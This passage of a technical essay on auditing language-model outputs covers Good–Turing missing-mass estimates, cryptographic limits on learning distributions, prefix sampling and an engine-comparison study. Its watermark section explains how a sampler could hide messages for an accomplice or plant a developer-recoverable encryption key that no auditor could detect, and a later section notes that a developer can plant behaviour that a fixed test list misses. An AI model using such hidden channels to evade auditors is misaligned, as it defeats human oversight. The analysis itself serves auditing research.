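The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that outputs are equally likely. In Arora and Zhang's example, one picture has a probability of 10 percent and the rest is spread over a huge number of pictures. A batch of only 20 then has about a 61 percent chance of containing a duplicate, and from that chance the formula would give a support of only about 200. They found a mild case of this in a generator of bedroom pictures, where 43 of 900 samples showed the same noise pattern. Duplicates therefore show that a model concentrates its probability on some outputs, but it may still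 be able to produce any number of others. The estimate is better read as an effective support size, the number of equally likely outputs that would repeat as often.

### The probability of everything unseen

Repetition also indicates how much of a distribution a sample has missed. The missing mass is the total probability of all outputs that the sample does not contain. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed an estimator for it while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

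missing mass ≈ (number of outputs seen exactly once) / (number of samples).

Good forgot the details of Turing's own justification, but a simple one is to set each sample aside in turn and check whether its output appears among the others. It is absent from the others if and only if it occurs once in the full set. The share of samples whose output occurs only once therefore estimates the chance that another draw would produce something new.

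In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model was asked "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" fifteen times and gave six different answers. Saudi Arabia came up eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Since three answers occurred once, the estimated missing mass is 3/15 = 0.20. The paper compares this with a true value of 0.21, but that value comes from a distribution constructed for the example, with 21 unseen answers at 1 percent each, not from further runs of the model.

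With so few samples, the estimate is fragile. If one of the single answers had come up twice and Saudi Arabia seven times, the estimate would have been 0.13. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee due to McAllester and Ortiz: with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n).

At 95 percent confidence, this comes to 0.16 for 1,000 samples and 0.05 for 10,000. For 15 samples it is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 0.5 when much of the sample consists of outcomes that appear only once. In the oil example, it changes the estimate from 0.200 to 0.204. Across their synthetic experiments, the corrected estimate of missing mass was about as accurate and stable as the uncorrected one.

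Good–Turing also estimates the total probability of outputs seen exactly k times, by multiplying the number of outputs seen k + 1 times by (k + 1)/n. This can fail badly for common outputs. In the example, the most frequent answer, Saudi Arabia, came up eight times and no answer came up nine times, so the formula gives Saudi Arabia a probability of zero. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) explains that the method works best for rare items, and that analysts switch to ordinary frequencies for items with counts above some threshold.

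An estimate of the missing mass doesn't determine how many answers are missing. A mass of 0.20 could be 20 answers at 1 percent each or two million at one in ten million. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) estimates the total number of answers by dividing the number of distinct answers seen by the estimated share of probability they cover. For the oil question, this gives 6/0.8 = 7.5 answers, whereas the constructed distribution has 27. The method works only if unseen answers are, on average, about as likely as seen ones, and they are usually less likely.

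The estimate can still help an auditor decide when to stop sampling. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) derives a rule to stop querying a generative model once further samples reduce the missing mass too slowly to be worth drawing. Auditors can also use the estimate to correct entropy calculated from observed frequencies, which tends to be too low because it leaves out unseen answers. McCabe and colleagues found this underestimation with ten answers per question from five language models.

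### Predicting what more samples would show

Good and Toulmin extended the method to predict how many new outputs would appear in further sampling. If Φ₁ outputs have occurred once, Φ₂ twice and so on, then t times as many further samples should bring about

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

new ones. Five more runs of the oil question, with t = 1/3, should add 1 − 0.22 = 0.78 new answers. The formula is reliable up to about t = 1 and can then become wildly unstable. For 45 more runs, with t = 3, the eight occurrences of Saudi Arabia contribute −3⁸, and the prediction is −6,570 new answers. Smoothed versions reduce the weight of the later terms to prevent this.

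*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used a smoothed version to estimate how many mathematical theorems language models know. The researchers asked each model for 20 theorems 30,000 times, checked the names against reference sites and merged different names for the same theorem. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's estimate was higher because a larger share of its theorems came up only once or twice.

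When Li and colleagues used part of the data to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain, the predictions came close. However, they tested this only up to t = 3, while the published totals use t = 100, equivalent to three million more queries. The 20 theorems in one reply are also not independent samples, since a model tends not to repeat itself within a list. Clearer prompts and a higher temperature also raised the totals. The figures are better read as rough predictions about one served configuration than as measurements of everything a model knows.

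### Grouping outputs

Sorting outputs into k categories replaces an enormous N with a small k. An auditor might label each reply to a medical question as a refusal, a referral to a doctor, sound advice or dangerous advice, and then work only with the labels. These are independent samples from a distribution with four outcomes. Keeping a final answer and discarding the reasoning trace is also a form of grouping. (Grouping by meaning raises problems of its own, which come up later.)

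Pote and Meel bound the number of samples needed to learn a distribution over k categories. If the number of samples is at least the larger of k/η² and 2 ln(2/δ)/η², the observed frequencies are within total variation distance η of the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten categories, a distance of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, 4,000 samples are enough, regardless of output length.

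Sometimes the auditor doesn't know where to draw the lines between categories. *Testing Data Binnings* (Canonne and Wimmer, 2020) studies this problem for outputs that have a natural order, such as measurements on a scale. Its test decides whether some way of cutting the scale into k intervals would give a specified set of probabilities. The test takes on the order of k/ε² samples, regardless of how finely the scale is divided. An auditor who fixed the intervals in advance would need only about √k/ε², but Canonne and Wimmer prove that without fixed intervals the number of samples must grow almost linearly with k. Searching for the intervals therefore takes a moderate number of extra samples. The result doesn't cover arbitrary ways of sorting free text, which has no comparable order.

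Grouping answers can hide a difference between two distributions but cannot create one. Canonne states this as the data-processing inequality, under which applying the same function to samples from two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them. The hidden difference may be trivial, like the full stop that distinguishes "Yes" from "Yes." in the earlier example, or it may be one the auditor should have caught. For example, two configurations might both refuse a question about a drug 40 percent of the time and name a dose 60 percent of the time. The first always names the correct dose, while the second names double the correct dose in half of the answers that give one. The total variation distance between them is 0.3, but an auditor who records only whether the model refused cannot tell them apart.

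In principle, two categories are always enough to measure the total variation distance between two distributions. One category holds every output that is more likely under the first distribution than under the second, and the other holds the rest. The probability of the first category differs between the distributions by exactly that distance. If the distance is 0.3, a few hundred samples from each distribution will show the difference. However, sorting outputs this way can be infeasible even for an auditor who has both models' code.

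## Can a distribution hide a pattern from every feasible test of its samples?

An audit can fail because the auditor has too few samples, or because finding the pattern in them would take too much computation. The √N and N/log N rates for testing distributions describe how many samples are needed, even for an auditor with unlimited computing power. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a few samples, or even one, can contain enough information to expose a pattern that no feasible computation will find.

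### A long output from a short seed

Suppose a sampler draws a 128-bit seed and uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch it into 1,000 bits. It has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, so its entropy is at most 128 bits. A thousand fair coin flips have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes and an entropy of 1,000 bits. The sampler always outputs a string that some seed produces, while coin flips give such a string with probability less than 10⁻²⁶², so the total variation distance between the two distributions is almost exactly 1.

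One sample is therefore enough for an auditor who knows the program and has unlimited time. The auditor runs the program on every seed and checks whether any output matches the sample. At 10¹⁸ seeds per second, this would take about ten trillion years. Waiting for a repeated output also takes too long. If every seed gives a different string, a 50% chance of a duplicate requires about 2 × 10¹⁹ samples, or 700,000 years of sampling at a million per second.

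A faster test would have to exploit some regularity in the strings. The success of a test T that accepts or rejects a string is

|P(T accepts an output of the generator) − P(T accepts coin flips)|.

The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test, this difference is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every fixed power c as the seed length n grows. For a single seed length, such as 128 bits, cryptographers instead estimate how much computation the best known attack would take. Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold (2023), in *Generative Models of Huge Objects*, point out that the definition depends on which tests we allow. Cryptographers usually allow at least every polynomial-time test, which includes counting the ones, looking for repeated blocks and running a file compressor. The compressor can't shorten the string, even though the program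 and a 128-bit seed together describe it completely.

Collecting more samples doesn't help the auditor, because if no efficient test of one sample has noticeable success, no efficient test of many samples does either. Suppose a test of 1,000 samples had a success of 0.1. If we started with 1,000 outputs of the generator and replaced them with coin flips one at a time, the test's chance of accepting would change by 0.1 in total, so at least one replacement would change it by 0.0001 or more. That replacement gives a test of a single sample with a success of at least 0.0001, because the auditor can produce the other 999 samples without help.

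### Certifying entropy and support size

If pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient audit based on independent samples can certify a sampler's entropy or support size in general. Suppose an efficient audit passed samplers with at least 500 bits of entropy at least two-thirds of the time, and samplers with 128 bits or less at most one-third of the time. Its pass rates for coin flips and pseudorandom strings would then differ by at least one-third, but no efficient test can distinguish the two that reliably. The same argument applies to support size.

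Samples can still easily show that a model has at least a small amount of variety. For example, a thousand samples without a repeat are overwhelming evidence against a model with only a thousand equally likely outputs. An auditor with access to the code might see that the sampler reads only 128 random bits, which limits its entropy to 128 bits.

The argument assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A proof that one-way functions exist would prove that P ≠ NP. *Learning with distributional inverters* (Binnendyk, Carmosino and colleagues, 2021) describes a result by Impagliazzo and Levin that predicting the next element of an efficiently generated sequence is feasible on average if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Without one-way functions,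 efficient samplers could hide far fewer patterns.

### Attaching a secret function to a random input

Anyone who knows a pseudorandom generator can copy its distribution by running it. A distribution becomes hard to learn when its sampler also contains a secret. In the definition of learning used by Kearns and colleagues, a learner receives independent samples from an unknown member of a known family of distributions. It must produce, in polynomial time and with high probability, a generator or an evaluator for a distribution close to the original.

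Their strongest negative result uses pseudorandom functions, each of which is easy to compute with its secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from one with random values, even if the algorithm can request values at inputs it chooses. The sampler draws a random 128-bit input x and outputs x followed by the 128-bit value f(x), where f is one of these functions. No efficient test without the key can distinguish these samples from random 256-bit strings.

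A learner that turned these samples into a good generator could produce new inputs with their correct values. Random guessing gets a value right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so such a learner would break the pseudorandom function. Replaying the pairs it had already seen would not make a good generator, because a million stored pairs cover only about 3 × 10⁻³³ of the distribution. A good evaluator would also break the function, because it would usually assign a higher probability to an input paired with its true value than to the same input paired with a random one.

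If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every distribution that small circuits generate, whether the algorithm must output a generator or an evaluator. The probability of a pair is 2⁻¹²⁸ if the value is correct and 0 otherwise, but checking the value requires a key that samples do not reveal. This obstacle differs from the counting problem that makes some OR-gate circuits hard to evaluate.

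*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, reports that pseudorandom functions remain hard to learn even when inputs are uniformly random and the learner may choose some of them. So fixing the first 128 bits and drawing the rest wouldn't help with this sampler. The survey also describes a construction by Naor and Reingold that computes pseudorandom functions with five layers of majority gates, if factoring certain numbers is hard. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1, much like a simple artificial neuron, so a shallow neural network could in principle compute such a function.

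### Noisy parity

A much simpler sampler can also produce a pattern that is hard to find. It draws n random bits, adds up the bits in a secret set of positions, and appends 0 if the sum is even or 1 if it is odd. With probability p, it appends the wrong bit. For example, if the secret positions are the first and third and the sampler draws 1101, those bits sum to 1 + 0 = 1, so it usually appends 1.

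Without the errors, each sample would be a linear equation about the secret, and slightly more than n samples would usually be enough to solve for it. If n = 1,000 and each equation has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 of them are all correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so picking a batch and solving it as if it had no errors will not work.

The samples contain enough information for the auditor to identify the secret. In 3,000 samples, the true secret agrees with about 90 percent of the appended bits, and almost certainly no other candidate agrees with as many as 85 percent. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates to check. The best known algorithm takes time 2^O(n/log n), according to *Free Fermion Distributions Are Hard to Learn* (Nietner, 2023), so its exponent grows almost as fast as n. Nietner finds the same difficulty in free fermion systems, a well-studied kind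 of quantum system. Learning an evaluator from samples of such a system's output is as hard as learning noisy parity, but the distribution is easy to learn from other measurements of the underlying quantum state.

Even a machine with very little memory can generate noisy parity. The automaton that Kearns and colleagues describe tracks only its position and whether the secret bits so far have an even or odd sum.

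*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) connects this example to language models through a quantity called logit rank. This is the rank of a table with a row for every possible beginning of an output and a column for every combination of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the next token's log-probability after that beginning and continuation, minus the average log-probability over all tokens. The rank is the smallest number of rows that can be scaled and added to produce all the others. For noisy parity, beginnings of the same length give at most two different rows, one for an even sum so far and one for an odd sum, so the rank is at most 2.

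Real language models have approximately low logit rank, meaning that tables of modest rank closely approximate their tables of logits. In experiments, the approximation kept improving as the rank rose from 5 to 500. But low rank does not make a model learnable from samples, as noisy parity shows. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gets around this barrier by letting the learner request next-token log-probabilities after any prefix.

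### Copying a distribution without understanding it

The noisy-parity argument rules out learning an evaluator. An auditor with a good evaluator could remove the noise by comparing the probabilities of a string followed by 0 and by 1, since the correct bit has the larger probability. A generator would only give the auditor more noisy samples like the ones they already have. Golowich and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can learn a distribution close to the original, but their theorem doesn't specify whether the algorithm must output a generator or an evaluator. The noisy-parity argument supports the theorem for evaluators.

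Kearns and colleagues also construct a family of distributions, which they call the hidden coin, where an auditor can learn a generator but not an evaluator. Each output contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and a second number y. With probability r, y is a perfect square modulo N, and otherwise it is not. Cryptographers assume that nobody can efficiently tell the two cases apart without the primes.

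To imitate this sampler, the learner stores many outputs, picks one at random and multiplies its y by a fresh random square. Multiplying by a square never changes whether y is a square, so the new outputs have almost the right mixture. The learner can therefore copy the distribution very closely, even though it has no feasible way to estimate r. Kearns and colleagues conjecture that any efficient learner must store a large part of its sample, which would mean it learns without finding a compact description.

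Weak pseudorandom functions only have to look random to algorithms that see their values at random inputs. *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling* (Pirnay, Sweke and colleagues, 2022) proves that they are enough to rule out an evaluator with a total variation error below 1/9. An evaluator can score a true value against a false one at any random input it is given, but a generator produces its own inputs, which may never include that one. The paper leaves open whether weak pseudorandom functions also rule out generators.

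| What the sampler outputs | Assumption | Learn a generator? | Learn an evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input and pseudorandom function value | One-way functions exist | No | No |
| Random input and weak pseudorandom function value | The function is weakly pseudorandom | Open in 2022 | No |
| Noisy parity | Noisy parity is hard to learn | Not ruled out | No |
| Hidden coin | Squares modulo N are hard to recognize | Yes | No |
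| OR gates with at most three inputs each | Small circuits cannot solve every #P problem | Yes | No |

These entries all concern efficient learning from independent samples on ordinary computers. In *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Sweke, Seifert and colleagues (2020) construct a family of distributions for which no ordinary computer can efficiently learn a generator, assuming that a problem related to discrete logarithms is hard, but a large, error-corrected quantum computer can. Pirnay and colleagues prove the same separation for evaluators. A pattern hidden from ordinary computers may therefore be learnable by a quantum computer.

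### Undetectable watermarks

A watermark is a practical use of a hidden pattern, changing how a model picks its tokens so that someone with a secret key can later recognize the model's text. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely words at 200 points in a reply. An ordinary sampler flips a coin each time, while a watermarking sampler can take its flips from a pseudorandom function of the key and the preceding text. A key holder who recomputes the flips will find that all 200 match the text. In text from another source, about 100 would match by chance.

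The preceding text must contain enough randomness, or the same prompt would keep producing the same reply and reveal the watermark. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) assumes that every sufficiently long stretch of output meets this requirement. A one-word factual answer has too little randomness to carry such a watermark.

The survey *SoK* (2024) calls a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original. This must hold even if the algorithm chooses each prompt based on earlier replies, so the guarantee covers more than independent samples. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes a scheme with this guarantee. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) proves such a guarantee by replacing its scheme's pseudorandom numbers with truly random ones. Any efficient test that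 could detect the change would also break the pseudorandom generator.

An undetectable watermark cannot noticeably change any quality score that an efficient program can compute, even one based on many outputs, because an auditor could then use the score to detect the watermark. The survey's argument applies to any efficiently computable measure, including the rate of refusals, insults or recognizable errors. Any pattern that no efficient test can detect cannot noticeably change how often an auditor sees something that an efficient program can recognize.

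Such a pattern could still benefit someone who has its secret key. Some watermarks encode a message, which a developer could use to identify the customer who generated a text or to pass information to an accomplice. If a user asks for a random encryption key, a sampler of this kind could return one that looks random to the user but that the developer can reconstruct. An auditor without the pattern's secret key could not detect this from the outputs.

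### Choosing the tests in advance

These constructions are worst cases, like the hard cases for computing probabilities, and many other families are easier to learn. Kearns and colleagues give efficient algorithms for learning circuits of parity gates without noise and mixtures of a few fixed strings with random errors.

For functions, cryptography is in a sense the only obstacle to learning. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves that each typical class of circuits either contains pseudorandom functions or is learnable, but not both. Here a class counts as learnable even if the learner takes much longer than polynomial time and needs a separate design for each input length.

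An auditor also may not need a copy that passes every feasible test. Hu and colleagues study how to learn a model that a chosen class of tests cannot distinguish from the original. In one of their settings, the original is a huge table of yes-or-no values, and the learner sees the values at random positions. For example, the table might record whether a chatbot with greedy decoding refuses each possible prompt.

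The method builds on earlier research into algorithmic fairness. The learner starts by predicting a refusal probability of 0.5 for every prompt. It then looks for a test in the class that separates its predictions from the real data by more than ε. One such test might count only refusals of medical questions. If the predictions include too few of these refusals, the learner raises its predictions for those prompts by ε and searches again. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least ε². The error starts at 0.25, so the process ends after at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 for ε = 0.05.

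This is efficient only if the learner can quickly find a successful test in the class whenever one exists. The learner can do that for a list of a thousand specific questions by trying them all, but not for the class of all polynomial-time tests if pseudorandom functions exist. On a pseudorandom function, the method might predict 0.5 everywhere, which would answer every question on the list correctly but predict no individual value better than a coin flip.

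The guarantee is weaker for small groups. With ε = 0.05, the predicted refusal rate could be off by 0.5 among prompts that make up a tenth of the total. Reducing that error to 0.05 requires ε = 0.005, which could take up to 10,000 corrections. Hu and colleagues note that efficient tests cannot enforce an exact support size, which here means the exact number of refused prompts, because checking it requires reading the whole table. Their learner can build the correct number into its model if someone supplies it.

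A model of this kind may be all that an auditor with a fixed list of questions needs. It offers less protection against a developer who knows the list and can plant a pattern that none of the listed tests covers. Some planted behaviour may also appear only on rare inputs, in which case the auditor lacks relevant samples rather than computation.

### Inputs that someone can sample

Generative models produce only samplable distributions, which are those that an efficient procedure can generate. This restriction might seem to exclude the worst cases. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a similar restriction helps in supervised learning, where a learner uses labelled examples to predict the labels of new inputs. The standard definition of learning requires success for every distribution of inputs, while the paper's definition requires it only for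 samplable ones. The paper constructs a class of labelling functions that takes exponentially many examples to learn under the standard definition, but only polynomial time under its own.

The construction uses an evasive set, a large set of inputs that every efficient sampler mostly misses, except for a limited number that the sampler's program can memorize. The labels are arbitrary inside the set and 0 outside it. If the inputs were spread evenly over the set, a learner would have to see a large share of them to do well. If an efficient sampler generates the inputs instead, the learner can do well by memorizing the labels it has seen and predicting 0 for everything else. Blanc and colleagues prove a similar separation for labelling functions that small circuits can compute, but that proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that some evasive sets have an efficient membership test.

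These theorems concern predicting labels, not learning the distribution of a model's outputs. Pseudorandom functions also remain hard to learn when inputs can be sampled efficiently, because they are hard even on uniformly random inputs, which anyone can generate by flipping coins. The result is still useful to an auditor who trains a classifier to predict which prompts a model will refuse, because the auditor can disregard hardness results that depend on prompts nobody could generate.

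## What changes if the auditor can choose how the output begins?

With prefix sampling, an auditor fixes the first part of an output and samples what comes next. This lets the auditor estimate the probability of a particular string, even one too unlikely ever to appear in an ordinary sample. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the string's length, whereas it grows exponentially if the auditor counts whole outputs. Prefix sampling also makes it possible, at least in theory, to estimate the distance between two models. It helps much less with estimating the probability of a final answer that follows a long reasoning trace.

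### Estimating a probability one token at a time

The chain rule says that a string's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. An auditor with logit access can read these conditional probabilities directly, while an auditor with prefix sampling has to estimate them. To estimate the probability of the fifth token, for example, the auditor supplies the first four, samples the next token m times, and calculates the fraction of samples that match the string's fifth token. Multiplying the fractions for all positions gives an estimate of the string's probability.

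A string of 20 tokens, each with a conditional probability of 0.5, has an overall probability of 0.5²⁰, or slightly less than one in a million. To estimate this to within about 10 percent by counting whole outputs, the auditor has to see the string about 100 times, because a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. Seeing it that often takes about 10⁸ samples.

With prefix sampling, the typical relative error of one estimated factor is √((1 − p)/(pm)), which is 1/√m when p = 0.5. Errors at different positions are independent and partly cancel, so the relative error of the product is about √(20/m). This equals 0.1 when m = 2,000, so the auditor needs 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 prefix samples. Each prefix sample is one token, compared with 20 tokens for a whole output. For a similar string of 40 tokens, the same relative error would take 160,000 prefix samples or about 10¹⁴ whole outputs.

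The reduction in draws depends on every conditional probability being reasonably large. Estimating a conditional probability of 0.001 to within 10 percent takes about 100,000 draws, and estimating one of 10⁻⁹ takes about 10¹¹. Prefix sampling therefore doesn't avoid the hardness of counting. With the formula sampler, for example, the auditor could fix a formula and draw only its truth value, but still could not tell a formula with one satisfying assignment in 2³⁰⁰ from a formula with none.

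### Counting by sampling

The method comes from research on counting problems. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) showed in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* that, for a large family of problems, anyone who can draw solutions almost uniformly at random can also count them approximately, and vice versa.

Suppose, for example, that we can draw satisfying assignments of the formula (x₁ or x₂) and not x₃ uniformly at random. We would find that x₁ is true in about two-thirds of them. Among those, x₂ is true in about half, and x₃ is always false. The assignment "true, true, false" therefore has a probability of about 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3. Since all satisfying assignments are equally likely, there must be about three of them. A formula with 300 variables would require 300 such fractions, but none has to be below one half, because we can always continue with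 the more common value of each variable. An auditor who wants the probability of a specific string cannot avoid its unlikely tokens this way.

The method needs a sampler that still works after some choices have been fixed. Fixing x₁ leaves a smaller formula, so a sampler that works for every formula can continue from there. No efficient sampler exists for all formulas unless NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently, but some other problems have good samplers, such as pairing off the members of two groups when only certain pairs are allowed. A language model meets the requirement automatically because it generates each token from whatever text comes before it.

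Theorists have since studied more general ways of narrowing a distribution. In the conditional sampling model, the tester names any set of outputs and receives a sample from the distribution restricted to that set. Adar credits two groups with introducing this model independently, one of them Canonne, Ron and Servedio. Nobody can ask a chatbot for a random reply from an arbitrary list of a billion replies, so researchers also study narrower kinds of request:

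- Pair conditions restrict the sample to two named outputs.
- Interval conditions restrict it to a stretch of an ordered list.
- Subcube conditions restrict each position in a string separately, much as a database query filters records by field.
- Prefix conditions fix the beginning of a string and leave the rest free.

A prefix algorithm also works with interval or subcube conditions because, unlike pair conditions, they let the tester keep splitting the set of outputs in two until only one remains.

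### The cost for a string of n bits

Adar proves that order n²/ε² prefix samples are enough to estimate the probability of a typical n-bit string to within a relative error of about ε. The best earlier method needed order n³/ε² samples, times logarithmic factors. In the example of 20 tokens with even odds and ε = 0.1, n²/ε² is 400/0.01 = 40,000, which matches the direct calculation.

The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence because the divergence between two distributions over strings is the sum of the average divergences at each position. If the auditor estimates the probability of one bit from m draws, the expected divergence between the estimate and the truth is at most 1/m, whatever the true probability is. Over n positions, the expected divergence is at most n/m. Taking m = n/ε² draws at each of the n positions keeps this sum to at most ε², and so keeps the total variation distance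 to order ε.

The same procedure gives the auditor an approximate copy of the whole distribution. A complete copy would require an estimate for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible beginnings, but the auditor can wait until someone asks about a string, then estimate and store only the n factors for that string. If a later string starts the same way, the auditor reuses the stored estimates for the shared beginning. All the answers then belong to one consistent distribution that is close to the original. The guarantee holds on average over outputs, so the estimate for a particular string with a very unlikely bit can still be badly wrong.

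Adar also proves that any method that is accurate for most outputs needs at least order n²/ε² draws. In the hard case, each next bit is a nearly fair coin, with a bias proportional to ε/√n. A string's probability depends on how many of its bits are the slightly likelier ones, and the auditor has to learn this share to within about 1/√n. Identifying the direction of a single bias takes order n/ε² draws, and estimating the share this precisely means doing so at order n positions. The proof applies only to strings of at least 4.5 × 10¹⁶ bits and relative errors below about 0.00002, so it shows how the required number of draws grows but gives no usable minimum for a text of ordinary length.

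### The distance between two models

An auditor who can calculate or estimate the probability of a string under two models can also estimate the distance between them. Price and colleagues start from a formula that expresses total variation distance as an average. Let A and B be the two models. For an output x drawn from A, calculate

1 − B(x)/A(x),

and replace the result with 0 if it is negative. The average over many outputs approaches the distance. Suppose A answers "yes" with probability 0.61 and B with probability 0.55. A "yes" scores 1 − 0.55/0.61 ≈ 0.098. A "no" scores 0 because it is more likely under B. The average is 0.61 × 0.098 ≈ 0.06, which is the total variation distance.

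With logit access, the auditor can calculate both probabilities exactly. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 outputs of any length are enough for a margin of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence. Generating an output of n tokens and scoring it under both models takes up to 3n queries, so 738 outputs of 500 tokens each would take up to about 1.1 million queries.

This is consistent with Watson's hardness result for comparing samplers from their code, because that result covers samplers whose outputs don't show all of their random choices, whereas a complete transcript does. The problem becomes hard again if the auditor wants the distance between the models' distributions over final answers.

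With only prefix samples, the auditor has to replace A(x) and B(x) with chain-rule estimates. The ratio B(x)/A(x) can then go badly wrong when the estimate of A(x) is too small. Price and colleagues instead draw each output from A or B with equal chance and average

|A(x) − B(x)| / (A(x) + B(x)).

This also averages to the total variation distance, but every score lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much one poor estimate can shift the average.

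They reduce the number of draws further with a technique called multilevel Monte Carlo. For most outputs, they make a rough probability estimate from a few draws per token. For a smaller number, they make both a rough estimate and a more careful one, and use the difference between the two to estimate the average error of the rough ones. Adding this correction gives nearly the accuracy of using careful estimates throughout, with far fewer draws.

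The table compares orders of growth, without constants or logarithms. K is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point. The numerical column assumes outputs of 500 tokens, K = 20 and an error of 0.05. The first entry in that column is for the easier task of testing whether the two distributions are equal.

| Access | Queries that are enough | Queries known to be necessary | Enough for 500 tokens |
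|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | At least √N for N possible outputs | √N | At least 10³²⁵ |
| Prefix samples | n²K/ε² | nK/ε² | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Exact logits | n/ε² | n/ε² | 2 × 10⁵ |

Price and colleagues leave open whether the extra factor of n for prefix samples is necessary. For logits, they prove that the number of queries cannot be reduced by more than a constant factor. Their hard example places each difference between two models after a long secret beginning, and each query reveals only about one more bit of that beginning.

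The decoding rule matters because it affects K, the number of possible tokens. An earlier estimator required work that grew with the size of the whole vocabulary, but Qwen's developers recommend sampling from only the top 20 tokens. In practice, K is slightly larger than 20 because numerical noise can change which tokens are in the top 20. Across five Qwen models, repeated queries increased the average number of possible tokens by at most about 10 percent.

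Noise in the returned probabilities can add relatively few queries. If each probability varies between identical queries by a fraction σ, the auditor needs on the order of (n + n²σ²)/ε² queries. With σ = 0.019 and n = 500 tokens, the noise term n²σ² is only about 90. The auditor still has to average repeated queries, because otherwise the noise makes a model and an identical copy of it appear to be some distance apart.

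### Two engines with the same weights

Price and colleagues used their logit method to compare vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. Both ran the same weights, from the small model Qwen3-0.6B, at temperature 1 with top-k set to 20. They asked for a story about a robot learning to paint and drew 512 continuations of 500 tokens from each program. They estimated the total variation distance at 0.586. At that distance, someone with unlimited computing power who saw one continuation could correctly guess which program produced it about 79 percent of the time.

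When both programs allowed a token in the text, its log-probability differed only slightly between them, with a standard deviation of 0.051. If such differences were independent, they would typically add up to about 0.051 × √500 ≈ 1.1 over 500 tokens, enough to make the whole text about three times as likely under one program as under the other. About half of the estimated distance came instead from texts in which one program had written a token outside the other's top 20, so the other program gave the entire text a probability of zero.

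The distance also depended heavily on the conditions of the test:

- With top-k set to 5, it rose to 0.86, and with top-k set to 100, it fell to 0.45.
- Across six prompts, it ranged from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story. The model was more confident about its next token when writing code.
- When the researchers recalculated the probabilities of the same texts in batches of 256 and 1,024, the estimates were 0.363 and 0.423.

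As with "Yes" and "Yes.", two programs can have very different distributions over complete texts and still give correct answers equally often. A fixed pass mark for total variation over long texts is therefore a poor test. If the pass mark were a distance below 0.1, an honest provider would fail just for switching from one program to the other.

Both programs have a built-in function that computes the probability of an existing text, but it runs different code from the function that generates text. SGLang's scoring function assigned zero probability to 37 percent of the texts that SGLang had just written. The researchers therefore made each program generate every text again, forcing it to choose the recorded tokens, and noted the probability at each step. This gave an estimated distance of 0.586, compared with 0.550 using the scoring functions.

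An auditor with only prefix samples would have struggled to measure this distance. On an artificial pair of distributions with a known distance of 0.388, Price and colleagues found that reaching a typical error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many queries with samples as with logits. The real texts were harder, because the least likely token in a typical text had a probability of only about 0.0008. With 250,000 draws per text, or 500 per position, such a token has about a two-thirds chance of never appearing. If it is missing from both programs' draws, both estimated probabilities are zero and the text counts as no difference. A simple version of the sampling method recovered only 0.16 of the 0.586. Prefix sampling makes the problem feasible in theory, but the auditor needs logits for comparisons like this one.

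### Learning a whole model by queries

Prefix sampling can also reveal some patterns that are infeasible to find from independent samples. One is noisy parity, in which the last bit is usually 1 if the bits in a secret set of positions have an odd sum, and 0 otherwise. To test whether position 7 belongs to the set, the auditor supplies a beginning with a 1 in position 7 and 0 everywhere else, then samples the last bit several times. It will usually be 1 if position 7 is in the set and 0 if it isn't. If there are 1,000 positions and the last bit is wrong 10 percent of the time, taking the majority of 21 samples for each position requires 21,000 samples and finds the entire set with about 99.9 percent probability. The same approach fails against pseudorandom functions.

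Noisy parity is an extreme case of low logit rank. In a model with logit rank d, the rows of the logit table for d beginnings are enough to produce all the other rows, so d numbers can hold the information that determines how a text may continue.

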